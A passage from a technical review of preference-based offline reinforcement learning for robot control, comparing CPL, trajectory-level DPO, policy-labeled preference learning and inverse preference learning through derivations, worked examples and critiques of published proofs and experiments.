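The same calculation shows that a reward and its optimal advantage lead to the same maximum-entropy policy, as Knox and colleagues had found for ordinary reinforcement learning. A two-stage pipeline that learned the advantage exactly would therefore produce the same policy as CPL. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) notes this equivalence but uses CPL because supervised learning avoids the difficulties of optimising a reward.

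Consistency rules out the incoherent scores that $g$ could produce, but it is no evidence that the robot has learned to open a drawer. It holds for labels of any quality and quantity, and even for a freshly initialised network that gives every action some probability. Hejna and colleagues also say that further comparisons only improve the implicit estimate of the person's reward. This doesn't follow from consistency, and it seems too strong, since a batch of mistaken labels could make the estimate worse.

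Even a perfect policy would not reveal the person's reward. Research on inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward from observed behaviour, has made this precise. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that for any policy with positive probabilities and any function $v$ of the state, exactly one reward makes that policy optimal and gives each state the value $v(s)$:

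$$r(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[v(s')].$$

The policy does not constrain $v$ at all. In a task with 100 states and four actions, a reward has 400 numbers. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so 100 remain undetermined. Using CPL's implicit advantage as the reward means setting $v$ to 0 everywhere. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) and *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derive the same family of rewards. The second paper then selects one member by a least-squares rule. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to general spaces of states and actions.

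A robot that repeats one task in one place does not need the person's reward, but the ambiguity matters when its surroundings change. Suppose a drawer opens when the arm pulls to the left. The implicit reward favours pulling left, while the person wants the drawer open. If the laboratory remounts the drawer to open to the right, retraining on the implicit reward would still favour pulling left, but retraining on the person's reward would teach the arm to pull right. Cao and colleagues show that the reward can be recovered, up to a constant, from the optimal policies for two different discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments. A CPL policy trained in one environment with one discount factor is not enough to do this.

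### What unlimited comparisons would recover

Hejna and colleagues also prove that CPL converges to the optimal policy for a judge's reward $r_E$ if the judge follows the maximum-entropy version of the regret model and the number of comparisons is unlimited. The proof has four steps.

1. The average loss reaches its minimum only when the policy predicts the judge's probability correctly for every pair of segments. The minimum is above zero, because a noisy judge sometimes gives the less likely answer.
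2. Equal probabilities mean equal differences between scores, so the learned score of every segment equals its true score plus one shared constant.
3. Two segments that are identical up to the last action differ only in the advantage of that action. The learned and true advantages in the last state therefore differ by the same amount, $d$, for every action.
4. Both sets of advantages must turn into probabilities that add up to 1. A shift of $d$ multiplies their total by $e^{d/\alpha}$, so $d$ is zero and the learned policy is the optimal one.

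Steps 3 and 4 differ from the published proof, which sums over the last action and uses the fact that the exponentials of the advantages add up to 1. In a discounted segment, the last advantage is multiplied by $\gamma^{k-1}$, so the exponentials add up to 1 only if $\gamma$ is 1. The published proof therefore covers only the undiscounted case, but the theorem seems sound, because the argument above works for any known discount factor above zero. Hejna and colleagues also cite the identifiability proof by Knox and colleagues, which requires optimal segments to have exactly zero regret. That is no longer true with a bonus for randomness, so identifiability has to come from the normalization instead.

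The theorem assumes that every possible pair of segments occurs repeatedly. Collecting more labels on the same clips does not meet this condition. Comparing all pairs among 2,500 clips of 64 steps produces about 3.1 million comparisons, but the clips still contain only 160,000 recorded actions. When actions are continuous, any finite set of recordings omits almost all possible actions, so many different policies can fit the labels equally well. The policy network must also be able to represent the optimal policy, which a single Gaussian may not be able to do.

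The theorem requires labels that follow regret, with random errors as in the Bradley–Terry model. It would not hold if the labels were perfectly reliable, though the identifiability result from Knox and colleagues would. If a judge always prefers one action to another, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the actions' log-probabilities grows, so no policy with finite log-probabilities minimises it. The delivery study tested the ordinary form of regret, so it offers only indirect support for the maximum-entropy form that CPL assumes.

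Finally, the learner has to know the judge's discount factor, though Hejna and colleagues suggest learning it together with the policy. The temperature also matters, because it determines how random the optimal policy behind the labels is. Their proof sets it to 1 for convenience, but an engineer working with real labels has to choose it.

### Whose behaviour follows the action

Cho and colleagues dispute that negative regret equals the optimal advantage, $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, which assumes that the robot behaves optimally after the action. They define negative regret as $Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^*(s)$, where $\pi$ is the policy that produced the segment. They argue that CPL treats every segment as if an optimal policy had produced it, which leads to a wrong interpretation of the results.

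In their example, data from a poor controller favour one state, while data from an optimal controller favour another. The poor controller cannot take advantage of the better state. Without knowing which controller produced which segment, a learner sees contradictory labels and attributes the contradiction to chance in the environment. Cho and colleagues therefore attach the controller to each segment and add a correction to CPL's score:

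$$\alpha \log \pi^*(a|s) - \alpha\, \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*; s,a).$$

The second term is the discounted sum of how far the actual controller departs from the optimal one in the states that follow the action. When the recordings do not identify the controller, Cho and colleagues assume a deterministic one that always takes the recorded actions.

Whether CPL needs this correction depends on how people judge clips. If they ask how good an action would be if a competent robot took over, they are judging by the optimal advantage, and the identity of the controller doesn't matter. But after watching a clumsy robot, a person may expect it to fumble the next step too and rate the clip lower as a result. Cho and colleagues used labels from a program, so we can't tell from their experiments which description fits people better.

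### When the advantage is positive

With a finite set of actions, no probability is greater than 1, so no advantage is greater than 0. With continuous actions, the policy gives densities instead, and the density of a Gaussian exceeds 1 at its peak whenever the standard deviation is below about 0.4. At a standard deviation of 0.1, the log-density at the mean is 1.38, and for an arm with seven such joints it is 9.7. The formula for the advantage still holds, but Hejna and colleagues describe the advantage as how much worse an action is than optimal behaviour, and a positive value can't be interpreted that way.

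Within one state, this changes little, because the difference between two actions' advantages is still the difference between their $Q$-values. The choice of units doesn't matter either, as long as the segments have equal lengths. Measuring a movement in millimetres instead of metres lowers its log-density by 6.9, but this happens in both segments and cancels.

Comparisons between different states cause more trouble. Suppose an arm inserts a peg in one segment and moves through open space in another. Inserting the peg requires precision, so the optimal policy has a standard deviation of 0.1 there, compared with 0.5 in open space. If the arm takes exactly the mean action throughout, both segments have zero regret in the ordinary sense, and a person should choose each half the time. In CPL, however, their scores differ by $\alpha \log 5$ per step. With $\alpha$ at 0.1 and no discounting, the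 difference reaches 10.3 over 64 steps, and the model predicts with near certainty that the person will prefer the peg segment.

This prediction is correct under the maximum-entropy objective. The bonus for randomness is larger in open space, which raises the value of the state and lowers the advantage of any single action. But people have no obvious reason to judge segments this way. If they treated the two segments as equal, their labels would push the policy towards similar spreads in both places, making it less precise at the peg or needlessly rigid in open space. A lower temperature reduces the mismatch for a given reward.

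### How far convexity goes

Hejna and colleagues call the CPL objective convex. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so an algorithm that keeps reducing the loss cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The CPL loss is convex in the log-probabilities because it applies the loss used in logistic regression to a weighted sum of them.

The constraint that the probabilities add up to exactly 1, however, is not convex. Hejna and colleagues argue that it is convex because the exponential function is, but this would be enough only if the probabilities had to add up to *at most* 1. For example, one policy might choose between two actions with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and another with probabilities of 10% and 90%. Averaging their log-probabilities gives each action a probability of 30%. These add up to 60%, so the average is not a valid policy.

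The claim partly holds when every state has some action that is missing from the data. The learner can give the leftover 40% of the probability to this action without changing the loss, so the problem is convex in the log-probabilities of the recorded actions. Offline recordings usually meet this condition, but a policy that puts 40% of its probability on an untested movement is undesirable.

In practice, engineers train the weights of a neural network, and the loss is not convex in those weights. In the Gaussian example, the loss is convex when the standard deviation is fixed, because the gap changes linearly with the mean. If the policy also learns its standard deviation, the gap contains a product of the two and the loss is no longer convex. Training may therefore stop short of the minimum that the theorem describes, as it may in any deep network. CPL's practical benefit is that its training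 targets, the labels, stay fixed, while the critic's targets in a two-stage pipeline change as the value network changes.

### Rankings and contrastive learning

A person may find it easier to put several clips in order than to judge them pair by pair. Hejna and colleagues adapt CPL to such rankings with the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The judge picks the best of $K$ segments, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If $\sigma^1$ is the best segment and $\sigma^K$ the worst, the probability of the ranking is

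$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \dots \succ \sigma^K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{S(\sigma^k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{S(\sigma^j)}}, \qquad S(\sigma) = \alpha \sum_t \gamma^{t-1} \log \pi(a_t|s_t).$$

With two segments, this is the Bradley–Terry model again. Suppose we add a third segment, with actions 0.5 and 0.4, to the Gaussian example, and the person ranks it in the middle. Its score is −1.272 when $\alpha$ is 1. The policy gives the first choice a probability of 61% and the second a probability of 76%, so the whole ranking has a probability of 47% and a loss of 0.760.

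Each factor has the form of a contrastive learning loss, which trains a network to score one positive example above a set of negative ones. Researchers often train image networks this way, with two altered copies of one photograph as a matching pair and other photographs as the negatives. In CPL, the positive example is a segment and the negatives are the segments ranked below it. Apart from the product over successive choices, this is the InfoNCE loss that Aaron van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2018. The version for pairs corresponds to noise-contrastive estimation, an older method.

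CPL is named for this resemblance, which also led Hejna and colleagues to expect that the method would work well with large networks and datasets, as contrastive learning has elsewhere. The resemblance also suggests that a segment is more informative when the learner contrasts it with many others. For densely labelled data, they therefore tried computing the pairwise loss for every pair of segments in a training batch. This slightly improved performance on some tasks in their experiments with camera images.

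## Using a reference policy: direct preference optimization for trajectories

CPL scores a segment using only the policy's log-probabilities. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a better-known method, compares them with those of a reference policy, a fixed policy that the new one should stay close to. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the method for language models, where the state is a prompt and the action is the whole response. The derivation assumes that both options start from the same state, which two clips of a robot seldom do.

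### The loss for one decision

Suppose a robot takes a single action and the episode ends. With a reference policy $\mu$, the objective in state $s$ is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[r(s,a)] - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\mu(\cdot|s)\big),$$

so the temperature $\alpha$ sets the price of departing from the reference. The argument that gave CPL its optimal policy applies here too, with the result

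$$\pi^*(a|s) = \frac{\mu(a|s)\, e^{r(s,a)/\alpha}}{Z(s)}, \qquad Z(s) = \sum_a \mu(a|s)\, e^{r(s,a)/\alpha}.$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(s,a) = \alpha \log\frac{\pi^*(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)} + \alpha \log Z(s).$$

$Z(s)$ is a sum over all possible actions, which for a language model means all possible responses, so nobody can calculate it exactly. But it depends only on the state. The Bradley–Terry model uses the difference between two rewards, and if both options start from the same state, $\alpha \log Z(s)$ cancels. The loss for one comparison is then

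$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = \alpha\log\frac{\pi(a^+|s)}{\mu(a^+|s)} - \alpha\log\frac{\pi(a^-|s)}{\mu(a^-|s)}.$$

Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing the reward as a log-ratio loses no information that comparisons could provide. Under mild assumptions, every reward equals such a log-ratio plus a term that depends only on the state, and comparisons cannot reveal that term. As in CPL, the gradient is larger when the policy ranks a pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues also found that without this weighting, a language model's output could become degenerate.

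The reference still affects which policy is optimal. Suppose the better of two actions has a reward 0.2 higher than the other, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. If the reference takes each action half the time, the optimal policy takes the better one 88% of the time. If the reference takes the better action only 20% of the time, the optimal policy takes it 65% of the time.

### What is left over when segments have several steps

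Over several steps, the log-ratio no longer equals the reward plus a constant for the state. It equals the optimal advantage, $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, where the values now include the penalty for departing from the reference. Since $Q^*$ is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, the reward of one step is

$$r(s,a) = V^*(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V^*(s')] + \alpha\log\frac{\pi^*(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)}.$$

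Without chance in the outcomes, the values in the middle of a segment again cancel in the discounted sum, leaving

$$\sum_{t=1}^{k}\gamma^{t-1} r(s_t,a_t) = \alpha\sum_{t=1}^{k}\gamma^{t-1}\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t|s_t)}{\mu(a_t|s_t)} + V^*(s_1) - \gamma^{k} V^*(s_{k+1}).$$

A person who judges by partial return therefore responds to the values of the start and end states as well as to the log-ratios. These values drop out of a comparison if both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task, where the value is zero. Otherwise they generally remain, and $V^*$ is unknown.

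The earlier goal example shows the effect of leaving out the value terms. The step that reaches the goal has a reward of 1, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and $\alpha$ is low enough for the penalty to be negligible. In one segment the robot starts three steps away and takes two steps towards the goal. In the other it starts two steps away and reaches the goal. Every action in both segments is optimal, but the partial returns are 0 and 0.9, so a person who judges by partial return prefers the second segment 71% of the time. The value terms match these returns exactly, at $0.81 - 0.81 = 0$ for the first segment and $0.9 - 0 = 0.9$ for the second. A loss without them can fit the label only through the action probabilities, so it lowers the probability of optimal steps taken further from the goal.

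Cho and colleagues write the leftover terms with an arbitrary function of the state and note that DPO sets this function to zero. They suggest that another choice might make training more stable. This seems to understate the problem with setting it to zero. Changing the function preserves the optimal policy, but it changes the partial returns of segments that start or end in different states, and therefore the labels the model predicts. Those labels would be right only if the function matched the person's own values for the states.

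This problem doesn't arise for language models. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) rederived DPO, treating each token (a word or piece of a word) as a separate action. Two responses to the same prompt share a starting state, both finish with an end marker, and each token predictably extends the text. The value terms therefore cancel, and the usual DPO loss also fits a reward for every token. A robotics laboratory could come close to meeting these conditions by returning the arm to the same position before each attempt and comparing only complete attempts. Clips of 64 steps cut from the middle of longer episodes don't meet these conditions.

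Even complete attempts leave an error if the outcomes depend on chance. The sum above then gains the term

$$\sum_{t=1}^{k}\gamma^{t}\big(V^*(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}_{s'}[V^*(s')]\big),$$

which measures how lucky the robot was at each step. Suppose again that a safe action yields 0 and a risky one wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. With $\alpha$ at 1 and a reference that takes each action half the time, the optimal policy takes the risky one 62% of the time, because its average reward is 0.5 higher. A person who judges by partial return almost always prefers a win to the safe result and the safe result to a loss. The risky action therefore wins half of its comparisons with the safe one, and DPO leaves the policy at 50%. Collecting more comparisons would not correct this, although the luck averages zero, because the logistic function turns a lead of 11 and a deficit of 10 into almost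 equal and opposite certainties.

### Regret with a reference policy

Under the regret model, the person's score is already a sum of optimal advantages, so no value terms arise. Hejna and colleagues replace each advantage with its log-ratio and obtain the score

$$S(\sigma) = \alpha\sum_{t=1}^{k}\gamma^{t-1}\log\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\mu(a_t|s_t)}.$$

The method is called CPL (KL). The two segments can start and end in any state, and lucky outcomes don't affect the comparison because an advantage averages over what might happen next. DPO is the special case where both segments have one step and start in the same state. The advantage is then $r(s,a) - V^*(s)$, and $V^*(s)$ cancels because it is the same for both segments, so return and regret predict the same labels.

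CPL (KL) also assumes that the person judging measures regret under the objective with the penalty. Hejna and colleagues suggest that this might be true of raters who see only a fixed set of behaviours and imagine little beyond them, though they knew of no earlier work on the idea. In their MetaWorld experiments, they cloned the recordings to get $\mu$ and then trained on the comparisons with the bias regularizer. The assumption was false there because the program that labelled the data followed the advantage without a reference, but the method still worked in many settings. They published the CPL (KL) results only as learning curves, and they chose plain CPL with the bias regularizer as their main version because it did well most consistently.

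The reference's log-probabilities for the recorded actions are fixed, so they only add a constant to each comparison in this loss. This constant changes the size of the comparison's gradient relative to CPL, but not its direction. In the earlier Gaussian example, a policy with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 gave the person's label a probability of 87% under CPL. If the reference is identical to that policy, CPL (KL) starts at 50% because the policy has not yet moved. The first update from this comparison is then nearly four times as large as under CPL.

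This adjustment can help in the peg example, where CPL predicted a near-certain preference for the insertion clip because the policy has a higher density there. If the reference policy is just as precise near the peg, the densities cancel and the prediction drops to 50%.

But the constants do not keep the policy near the recordings. Suppose the comparisons in some state cover only two of three possible actions. If the policy halves the probability of both and moves the freed probability to the third, the difference between the first two actions' log-probabilities stays the same, whatever the reference is. The KL penalty in the original objective would prevent a large shift like this, but the loss enforces that penalty only if the comparisons cover all the actions. This is probably why Hejna and colleagues also kept the bias regularizer.

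### Recording which policy made each segment

Policy-labeled preference learning (PPL), which Cho and colleagues presented at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, builds on their objection that CPL treats every segment as if an optimal policy had produced it. They call the resulting error "likelihood mismatch."

To correct it, they need to know how much the robot loses by continuing with its actual controller $\pi_b$ after an action, instead of switching to the optimal policy. They prove that

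$$Q^*(s,a) - Q^{\pi_b}(s,a) = \alpha\,\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_b\,\|\,\pi^*; s,a),$$

where the right-hand side is the correction that they add to CPL's score. The reward does not appear, so a learner can estimate this loss from the two policies alone.

An exact estimate would require running the old controller from every step of every segment. Cho and colleagues instead look $L$ steps ahead in the recorded segment and use the score

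$$S(\sigma) = \alpha\sum_t\Big[\log\pi(a_t|s_t) - \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log\frac{\pi_b(a_{t+l}|s_{t+l})}{\pi(a_{t+l}|s_{t+l})}\Big].$$

The contrastive KL term is the difference between the two segments' look-ahead terms. It is meant to pull the learned policy towards the controller that produced the preferred segment and push it away from the one that produced the rejected segment. Without any look-ahead, the method reduces to CPL. According to the paper, it also becomes DPO if the reference policy produced all the segments. But in this formula, only the look-ahead terms turn into DPO's log-ratios, and the current action still has no reference.

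The formula has another consequence that they do not discuss. Knowing the old controller's log-probabilities changes how much a comparison counts but not the direction of its update, because they are fixed, like those of a reference policy. In an appendix, they also write the term with full KL divergences, which would pull the policy towards everything the old controller might have done. When the real controller is unknown, they assume a deterministic one, so $\pi_b$ drops out and leaves CPL with different weights. The first action of a segment counts once, and every action after the first $L$ counts twice. With $L$ at 10 and 64 steps per segment, this is close to CPL at double the temperature.

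#### The experiments

Cho and colleagues tested PPL on six MetaWorld tasks. For each task, they recorded one collection from controllers that succeeded about half the time, and a mixed collection that added controllers that succeeded 20% of the time. They cut out and labelled segments largely as Hejna and colleagues did. The baselines were CPL, P-IQL and behaviour cloning on the preferred segments. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over the six tasks.

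| Recordings and comparisons | Cloning of preferred segments | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% controllers, dense | 58 | 63 | 51 | 68 |
| 50% controllers, sparse | 55 | 69 | 51 | 72 |
| Mixed controllers, dense | 43 | 52 | 34 | 57 |
| Mixed controllers, sparse | 44 | 58 | 40 | 66 |

PPL has the best average in every row, with about 6% of P-IQL's parameters. Much of its lead over P-IQL comes from one task, picking an object out of a bin, and without that task the lead shrinks to between 1 and 5 points. P-IQL does better in all four settings of the door-opening task. Cho and colleagues noticed that PPL collected the highest reward on that task while often failing to open the door, which they attribute to an imprecise reward function.

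PPL's lead over CPL is much larger, but it depends heavily on the data. When Cho and colleagues trained both methods on the recordings that Hejna and colleagues had published, PPL averaged about 65% and CPL about 64% with dense comparisons, and about 63% and 62% with sparse ones. Hejna and colleagues had removed the steps after each success so that successful steps would not dominate the segments. Cho and colleagues kept those steps in their own recordings, and acknowledge that their labels may also have been noisier. On the bin-picking task with dense comparisons, CPL reached 76% on the published recordings and 23% on the new ones, even though controllers with similar success rates had produced both.

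Likelihood mismatch probably does not explain this drop. The labels came from the critic of a fully trained controller, so they appear to follow the optimal advantage, as CPL assumes. A clumsy controller would not have lowered the score of a good action. The test of the policy labels also supports the theory less than the averages suggest. On recordings from the 50% controllers, assuming deterministic controllers instead of using the true ones reduced performance only slightly. Since that version is nearly CPL with a higher temperature, much of the gain on those recordings may come from the weights. Running CPL at a temperature of 0.2, instead of the 0.1 used for both methods, would be an easy way to check this.

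On the mixed recordings, the true labels helped substantially. This result is the better evidence that a laboratory should record which controller made each clip, which takes almost no effort. But if the labels did follow the optimal advantage, the benefit must come from something other than a better model of the judge, perhaps from weighting the comparisons more suitably.

Cho and colleagues also tried PPL online, where the robot keeps collecting data and the policy that produced each segment is always known. Each comparison paired a segment from the newest policy with one from a recent earlier policy. On five MetaWorld tasks, PPL learned from scratch about as well as PEBBLE, a two-stage method that begins with unsupervised exploration. PPL used 9% as many parameters as PEBBLE and did not need the bias regularizer. The results were sensitive to which segments were compared.

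### Changing other assumptions

A comparison gives one overall judgement, so it can reward a fast movement that endangers someone nearby. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2025) address this with PreSa, which extends CPL (KL) with a label that marks each segment as safe or unsafe. PreSa scores each segment by the usual sum of log-ratios minus the average score over the recordings. A second loss pushes safe segments above this average and unsafe ones below it.

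Gong and colleagues use this safety loss as a constraint when fitting the policy to the comparisons. A multiplier sets the weight of the constraint relative to the preferences, so training can make an unsafe clip less likely even if it was preferred. The method needs no separate cost model and no comparisons about safety, which are expensive to collect. In continuous control tasks with both program-generated and human labels, they report safe policies with high rewards, and better results than offline safety methods that had access to the true reward and cost. The latter result is surprising enough to deserve an independent test.

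*Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Srinivasan and Knottenbelt, 2025) uses no human comparisons. The method draws two actions from the current policy in the same recorded state, so the term that depends only on the state cancels exactly as in DPO. A $Q$-function trained on ordinary rewards supplies the reference, and a model of the recordings supplies the preference, so the action more typical of the data is preferred. The method also fits the size of the gap between the two actions, whereas DPO uses only which one was preferred. It avoids the value terms in a continuous control task, but it needs the reward and the critic that direct methods try to do without.

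PPL's objective has no reference policy. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) adds one by replacing $\alpha\log\pi^*$ with the log-ratio. The paper applies this to text, where a token's effect is certain, and notes that mismatch from random transitions does not arise there. Using the same combination on a robot would require the identity of the old controller and a good estimate of the reference policy.

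### When a reference is worth having

A reference policy is most useful when the laboratory already has a competent controller and wants to use the comparisons to correct a few of its behaviors. It also helps when the clips come from places that require different degrees of precision, as in the peg example. Using a reference adds little computation, because a program can calculate its log-probabilities for the recorded actions once and store them.

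The laboratory also needs to calculate those log-probabilities, which is simple for a Gaussian policy but hard for the diffusion and flow policies common on larger robots. If the controller that made the recordings is no longer available, Rafailov and colleagues recommend training a reference on the preferred responses alone. The equivalent for a robot is to clone only the preferred segments, which brings the reference closer to what the person wants but halves its training data.

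A poor reference limits the policy most where good actions are rare. If the reference takes the right action 1% of the time and that action's advantage is 0.2 higher than the alternative's, even the optimal policy takes it only 7% of the time at $\alpha = 0.1$. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.02 raises this to more than 99%, but makes the policy move much further in response to mistaken labels. A narrow Gaussian reference is even worse. With a standard deviation of 0.1, an action 0.5 away from the mean has a log-density 12.5 below the peak. At $\alpha = 0.1$, this action needs an advantage 1.25 higher than the mean action's to be equally likely, which is more than the whole reward for opening the drawer.

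A cloned reference can also differ from the controller it imitates. An error of 0.1 in the log-density at each step adds up to 6.4 over a 64-step clip if it always has the same sign, as it might in a part of the workspace that the clone fits badly. With $\alpha$ at 0.1 and no discounting, this is enough to turn an even comparison into a 65% prediction, and training will then change the policy to compensate for a preference that comes only from the reference's error. Recordings from a mixture of controllers make such errors more likely, since a single Gaussian averages over them. For such data, plain CPL with the bias regularizer seems the safer starting point.

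## Fitting a value function instead: inverse preference learning

DPO scores segments by their log-ratios and leaves out the values of each segment's start and end states, which are unknown. Inverse preference learning (IPL) estimates these values. It trains a $Q$-function on the comparisons, along with a value function, and derives the policy from the two. Unlike CPL, IPL can therefore keep the partial return as its model of the judge.

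### Reading a reward off a Q-function

For a fixed policy $\pi$, the implicit reward in IPL is

$$r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V^\pi(s')].$$

Here $V^\pi(s')$ is the average of $Q(s',a')$ over the actions that $\pi$ would take, so $Q$ and $\pi$ together determine the reward. In a task with finitely many states and actions, the equation becomes $r = (I - \gamma P^\pi)Q$, where the matrix $P^\pi$ holds the transition probabilities between state-action pairs. The matrix $I - \gamma P^\pi$ always has an inverse when $\gamma$ is below 1, so rewards and $Q$-functions correspond one to one. Hejna and Sadigh conclude that a separate reward network is redundant. The identity comes from imitation learning, where Divyansh Garg and colleagues used it in 2021 in IQ-Learn, which fits a $Q$-function to expert demonstrations.

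IPL puts this implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = \sum_t r_Q(s_t^+,a_t^+) - \sum_t r_Q(s_t^-,a_t^-).$$

In an example comparison between two single steps, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the preferred action has a $Q$ of 1.0 and leads to a state worth 0.8, so its implicit reward is $1.0 - 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.28$. The rejected action has a $Q$ of 0.9 and leads to a state worth 0.95, so its implicit reward is $0.9 - 0.9 \times 0.95 = 0.045$. The model assigns a probability of 56% to the person's choice. Most of the rejected action's $Q$ comes from the good state that follows it, and a person who judges by partial return gives no credit for that state.

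The value terms also fix the problem in the goal example, where DPO lowered the probability of optimal steps. One robot walked from three steps away from the goal to one step away, and the other started two steps away and reached it. With the correct $Q$ and $V$, the first robot's implicit rewards are $0.81 - 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0$ and $0.9 - 0.9 \times 1 = 0$, and the second robot's are 0 and 1. The loss can therefore fit a preference for the second clip without penalizing any action in the first. When an episode has only one action, there is no next state, so $Q$ equals the reward and the version of IPL with a KL penalty becomes DPO.

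### Fixing the level of the rewards

If we add 0.1 to every reward in the single-step example, the implicit rewards become 0.38 and 0.145 and the prediction stays at 56%. But every $Q$ rises by $0.1/(1-0.9) = 1.0$, because the extra 0.1 recurs at every future step. Both versions fit comparisons between equally long segments equally well. Hejna and Sadigh point out that this is dangerous for algorithms that raise $Q$ in small steps until it reaches its optimum. If the implicit reward keeps rising, so does the optimum, and $Q$ can grow without limit.

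IPL therefore adds a penalty, $\lambda$ times the average squared implicit reward. (The $\lambda$ in CPL's bias regularizer is a different parameter.) Among the shifted versions of the example, the penalty is smallest for the one with rewards of 0.1175 and −0.1175, which are symmetric around zero. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that such a regularizer in IQ-Learn picks one reward from a family of equivalent ones but does not identify the true reward. The same applies to IPL. The choice may matter for the simulated hopper, whose episodes end when it falls.

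Hejna and Sadigh set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for the walking and hopping tasks and to 4 for Robomimic. The penalty discourages large rewards for individual steps, so it restrains predictions less when segments are longer. With $\lambda$ at 4 and one comparison of single steps, the best fit gives the recorded label a probability of only 56%. If each segment has 64 steps, rewards of about 0.046 per step are enough to raise the probability above 99%.

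### The training loop

In the main version of IPL, which borrows its value update from IQL, each round has four steps.

1. Draw a batch of comparisons and a batch of unlabelled steps. In the experiments with human labels, these contained 8 comparisons and 256 steps.
2. Hold $V$ fixed and update $Q$ to reduce the preference loss plus the penalty.
3. Update $V$ as in P-IQL.
4. Update the policy by weighted behaviour cloning, again as in P-IQL, with the weight $e^{\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s))}$ on each recorded action. This technique has the name advantage-weighted regression.

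Step 2 implicitly performs dynamic programming, which works out values backwards from later states. If training fits $Q$ completely while $V$ stays fixed, the result is $Q = r^* + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V]$, where $r^*$ is the reward that minimises the penalised preference loss. A two-stage pipeline makes the same update with its reward network's output in place of $r^*$. In the goal example, if all values start at 0 and $r^*$ is correct, only the last step before the goal has a positive $Q$ after the first round. In the second round the value reaches the position before it, and each later round carries it one step further back.

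For step 3, IPL uses the expectile loss,

$$\big|\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)\big|\,u^2, \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}(u<0)$ is 1 when $Q$ lies below $V$ and 0 otherwise. With $\tau$ at 0.7, an action whose $Q$ lies above $V$ gets a weight of 0.7, and one below gets 0.3. If the recordings contain two actions equally often in some state, with a $Q$ of 0 and 1, $V$ settles at 0.7 instead of the average, 0.5. *Learning While Deploying* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for fleets of robots, describes the advantage: the estimate leans towards the better recorded actions without a search for the action with the highest $Q$. Such a search could settle on a movement that is absent from the recordings and whose $Q$ is a guess. The estimate still depends on how often good actions occur. If the better action accounts for only one recorded step in ten, $V$ falls to about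 0.21.

A second version of IPL takes its value update from an algorithm called XQL, or extreme Q-learning, and uses the linex loss:

$$e^{z} - z - 1, \qquad z = \frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\alpha}.$$

This loss is smallest when $V(s) = \alpha \log \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}]$, where $\mu$ is the policy behind the recordings. This is the exact value of the state under the objective that penalises departures from $\mu$. For the two equally frequent actions, it gives 0.93 when $\alpha$ is 0.1 and 0.62 when $\alpha$ is 1. The exponential in the loss makes a low temperature $\alpha$ risky, because at $\alpha = 0.1$ a single $Q$ that lies 1 above $V$ adds about 22,000 to the loss. Hejna and Sadigh used much higher temperatures, 2 and 5. They made the expectile version their main one because earlier two-stage work had used IQL, so comparing their method with that work would isolate the effect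 of the implicit reward.

In both versions, the policy does not affect $Q$ or $V$, so it could be trained once at the end. Hejna and Sadigh trained it alongside the other networks to plot its progress. They also built a smaller version that has no value network and instead estimates $V(s)$ as the $Q$-value of the current policy's action. In this version, the policy does affect the implicit reward.

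### What unlabelled recordings add

Only the comparisons carry information about what the person wants, but the penalty, the value update and the policy update also use unlabelled recordings. For an unlabelled step, the only term in the loss for $Q$ is

$$\lambda\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')\big)^2.$$

This is the ordinary squared error for training a critic when the reward is zero. An unlabelled step therefore passes value back from the next state, while the penalty pulls the step's own reward towards zero. Training on similar steps in the comparisons can push that reward away from zero.

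Hejna and Sadigh found that updating $V$ on both comparisons and unlabelled recordings worked better than using comparisons alone. The unlabelled recordings also give the policy more examples to imitate, weighted by their estimated advantage. If there are no such recordings, IPL reuses the steps inside the compared segments.

Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) make greater use of unlabelled data in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*. They first use it to learn a compact representation of successor measures, which describe how much a policy will visit each part of the task. Combining these visits with any reward gives a value function, so most of the difficult prediction over time is done before anyone labels a clip. The comparisons then guide a search through the learned representation and some fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues report that this needs fewer comparisons than other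 offline methods. The method seems well suited to a laboratory with many recordings and few labels.

### What the convergence theorem promises

Hejna and Sadigh prove that IPL converges to the optimal policy for

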